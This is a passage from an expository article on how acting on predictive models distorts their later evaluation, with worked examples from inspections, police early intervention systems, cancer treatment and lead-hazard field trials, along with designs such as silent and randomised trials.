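The 34% is right if the unvisited facilities on the list were as likely to fail as the visited ones, which is doubtful when inspectors choose where to go. Suppose a model lists 100 restaurants. Inspectors following up complaints have visited 40 of them and found violations at 20, so a later-period test gives a precision of 50%. If 12 of the 60 unvisited restaurants also have violations, the true precision is 32%. The city then adopts the model and inspects all 100, so precision in the first cohort after deployment is 32%. An analyst comparing that cohort with earlier ones would conclude that the model had deteriorated, although neither the model nor the restaurants had changed.

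Recall, the share of all violations that the list contains, is overestimated instead. If the city's other 900 restaurants have 90 violations, the list contains 32 of the 122 violations, or 26%. But if inspectors now visit only the listed restaurants, every violation on record comes from the list, and recall appears to be 100%.

The number of recorded outcomes can stay about the same while the cases that produce them change. MDRC, a research organisation, describes a child-welfare screening tool that led staff to investigate a different group of children without substantially raising the share they investigated. Records from before and after such a change describe different groups of children.

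Looking harder for events can also increase the number recorded. Stanford's chapter describes a model that sends extra police patrols to one neighbourhood. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a year and police record 20% of them. If the extra patrols raise that to 40% in the first neighbourhood, the records show 40 crimes there and 20 in the other. The next test of the model would then appear to confirm a difference in crime that doesn't exist.

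In some projects, the outcome of interest has never been recorded. Chicago's health department wanted to find lead hazards in homes before children were poisoned, and a team built a model to predict which children were at highest risk. The department had not carried out such investigations before, so no records showed which homes had hazards. *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (Potash, 2017) reports that the team instead tested the model against the blood lead levels of children born in 2011. Those results measure how well the model finds children with high blood lead, which is related to whether their homes have hazards but not the same.

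### When an intervention prevents the predicted event

Police departments use early intervention systems to identify officers at risk of an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force, and offer them training or counselling. Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues describe building such systems in *Tech Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville*. They point out that if the interventions worked perfectly, the system would appear to have 0% precision even if every prediction had been right.

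If a share $p$ of the flagged officers would have had an incident, and counselling prevents a share $e$ of those incidents, the measured precision is

$$p\,(1-e)$$

| | Flagged officers who would have had an incident | Incidents prevented | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, useful counselling | 30% | Half | 15% |
| Weak model, useless counselling | 15% | None | 15% |

A rolling test might give a score of 30% in each year before deployment and 15% in the first year after it. This would look like drift, but the analyst couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model had got worse or the counselling had worked.

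Refitting the model, the usual remedy for drift, can do harm when decisions affect the outcomes. Suppose a department has two groups of 100 officers, whose annual risks of an incident are 30% and 20%. It can counsel 100 officers a year, and counselling halves an officer's risk that year. It counsels the first group, and the groups have 15 and 20 incidents, 35 in total. A model refitted on that year's records rates the second group as riskier, so the department counsels that group the next year. The total rises to 40, with 30 incidents in the first group and 10 in the second. After the next refit, the department switches back to the first group. Recording who received counselling would not solve this, because everyone in the higher-risk group received it, leaving no data on that group's risk without it.

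This problem may barely affect past records. Naveed and colleagues found it minor in the data they used to build their systems, because departments had rarely intervened. It grows as a department begins to trust and use its model.

### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

A decision based on a prediction can also make the prediction come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving it to the patients it was helping.

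Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival for patients with fast-growing ones from 20% to 40%.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Deaths within six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
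| After, only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's ranking becomes more accurate because the patients it ranked lower now do worse. Testing the model on this later cohort would therefore make it look successful.

Acting on a model's predictions can also lower its measured performance. The earlier hospital model, which separated patients with a 30% risk from an equal number with a 10% risk, had an AUC of 0.66. If the risk is of a heart attack and doctors give 100 high-risk patients a preventive treatment that halves it, 15 fewer patients have heart attacks and the AUC falls to 0.56. An analyst who judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

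Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out whether a rise or a fall in a model's performance after deployment is a good sign in a simple setting, where the model has one yes-or-no input and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
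| Patients with a good prognosis | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals could apply the table directly. Their earlier practice will have been mixed, and the table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, because AUC also changes when it doesn't. Even without these assumptions, one can't interpret a rise or fall in AUC until one knows what staff did with the predictions.

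Calibration is more sensitive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and survival is now 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any group's outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or the changes in treatment had no effect. If calibration was good before deployment and poor afterwards, outcomes have changed, but they may have improved or worsened.

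The cancer centre is invented, and the paper's other results come from proofs and simulations, in which harmful use could raise AUC by more than 0.1. These results show that the harm is possible without extreme assumptions, but they don't measure how often it occurs. The example does reflect a real practice, since doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile.

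### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores live cases, but staff don't see the scores. Their decisions follow existing practice, so the model can't prevent or cause the events it predicts. The test also uses the data as they arrive.

Naveed and colleagues met several problems of the kind that live use exposes. Some of the data stopped updating, and about two months later the model began to produce strange results. The Charlotte records included officers from neighbouring departments that shared its computer system, who could never have had an incident on file. Two random forests fitted to the same data could have equal precision yet flag quite different officers. The team needed at least 10,000 trees before two forests would agree on more than 90% of the flagged officers.

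*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to test the Charlotte model on new outcomes by monitoring its performance for the year after the data ended on 1 July 2015. Such a test measures accuracy fairly as long as nobody acts on the predictions. It can't show whether counselling would have helped, and outcomes that nobody checks stay missing. Not acting on predictions also means withholding warnings that may be right, which is hard to justify for long in a hospital.

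### Acting on a random part of the list

A field trial can fill in the missing outcomes, but splitting the population at random between two methods can bias the results. Potash considered how Chicago could compare two ways of choosing 100 homes to investigate for lead. One design splits the children at random into two halves and takes the top 50 homes from each, using a different method for each half. Those 50 homes are not a random sample of the 100 that the method would choose from all the children. Finding 50 may mean going down only to rank 90 of the full list, or as far as rank 110, and the estimate is biased if precision changes around those ranks.

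His alternative has three steps:

1. Make both lists of 100 from all the children.
2. Set aside the homes that appear on both lists, since they can't affect the difference.
3. Investigate 50 homes drawn at random from what is left of each list, and multiply the difference in hazard rates by the share of each list that the other doesn't contain.

If two lists of 100 homes have 40 homes in common, each has 60 homes that the other lacks. Investigators inspect a random 50 of those 60 from each list, and find hazards in 25 of the 50 from the first list and 10 of the 50 from the second, a difference of 30 percentage points. The shared homes contribute equally to both lists' precision, so the first list's precision is higher by an estimated 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points.

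Potash simulated both designs for about 30,000 children in homes built before 1978, when the US banned lead paint in housing, comparing the model with choosing at random. The model's true advantage was 28.2 points. The obvious design estimated it at 29.1 on average and the alternative at 28.2, each with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The obvious design's bias was small relative to the noise, though for lists of other lengths it reached about a tenth of the model's precision. He advised the health department to use the alternative, which costs no more. By his figures, 100 investigations would be plenty to show that the model beats random choice, but far too few to show that it beats a decent existing method by five points.

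Random inspections can also correct the recall figure. If inspectors visit 90 of the 900 unlisted restaurants at random and find 9 violations, each represents ten, so the estimate for all 900 is 90 violations.

To learn whether acting on the list helps, the agency has to randomise the intervention too. Suppose a police department flags 200 officers and counsels a random half. If 30 of the uncounselled officers and 15 of the counselled officers have an incident, the model's precision is 30% and the estimated effect of counselling is a reduction of 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. The trial separates $p$ from $e$, which the department could not do with any number of later cohorts if it counselled everyone on the list.

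### Randomising who uses the model

Staff may ignore a model or follow it badly, and a trial of the intervention alone doesn't measure that. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test of whether deployment is safe. In this design, doctors are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, and the average outcomes of all the patients in each group are compared. Randomising patients instead would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

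Trials of this kind need many patients because the outcomes of patients who share a doctor are correlated. If each doctor treats $m$ patients whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average outcome is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent patients. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 3.45, so 1,000 patients give about as much information as 290 independent ones.

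Liu, Raji and colleagues cite two trials with very different results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, but the trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the predictions. In an earlier trial, a random group of caseworkers received a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions, and past records could not have revealed that they would.

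Where nobody has run a trial, researchers compare outcomes before and after deployment, which is weaker evidence than a trial because other things change at the same time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) examined the system in Phoenix using records on more than 2,000 officers from 2016 to 2020. The system's introduction was not significantly associated with a fall in problem behaviour. The study also tested how well the system's rules identified at-risk officers, and none had a predictive validity above 4%. If counselling went mostly to the wrong officers, it could hardly have reduced total problem behaviour by much, so the result is little evidence on whether counselling works.

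### The reply from defenders of temporal validation

Defenders of temporal validation can point to Phoenix as a case where a test on past records would have been enough to reject the system. Such a test requires only records and computing time. A rolling test can compare 200 recipes, whereas a trial can usually compare two or three and takes at least as long as the outcome window. It therefore makes sense to discard weak models with a rolling test before running a trial.

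Carton and colleagues used past records from Charlotte to compare their random forest with the police department's existing system, which flagged officers who passed fixed thresholds such as three uses of force in 90 days.

| | Officers flagged | Flagged officers who had an adverse incident | Precision | Share of the 83 officers with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 667 | 43 | 6.4% | 52% |
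| New model | 475 | 48 | 10.1% | 58% |

The new model found slightly more of the officers with incidents while flagging 192 fewer people. The comparison slightly favours the new model, because the existing system was in use at the time and any incident it prevented would have counted as a false alarm. There were so few interventions that this effect must have been small.

A poor score on records from a live system is harder to interpret. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this could partly reflect a benefit, if doctors acted on the alerts and prevented some cases. That is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. If the alarm really caught 60 of every 100 patients heading for sepsis, early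 treatment would have had to prevent 40 of those 60 cases for the alarm to appear to miss 67% of the cases that remained, and few treatments are that effective.

The defenders' main argument is that finding the right people and helping them are separate tasks. If $r_i$ is person $i$'s risk without help and $e_i$ is the share of that risk that help removes, acting on a list prevents

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{list}} r_i\,e_i$$

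events on average. If $e_i$ is the same for everyone, the best list contains the people at highest risk. Temporal validation on records from before deployment can then choose the list, and a trial has only one number left to estimate. The gain from a better model may also be modest next to the gain from acting at all. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, found that counting an officer's past complaints predicts misconduct less well than machine learning but costs less to deploy. They calculated that preventive programmes aimed with that count alone would pay for themselves.

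The argument fails when $e_i$ varies widely, as it does in the radiotherapy example. There, a more accurate survival model would only have been better at identifying the patients whose treatment the centre should not have withdrawn. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that researchers in that position model the treatment effect directly, which requires either randomised data or strong assumptions about why past patients were treated.

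After deployment, temporal validation can continue only on cases that the model's list didn't affect. An agency could handle a random tenth of each year's list under its usual practice and measure the model's precision on that tenth. With a list of 100, that is ten people a year, so a measured precision of 30% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. To detect a change in precision, the agency would have to combine many years of results or leave more people without help that might have worked.
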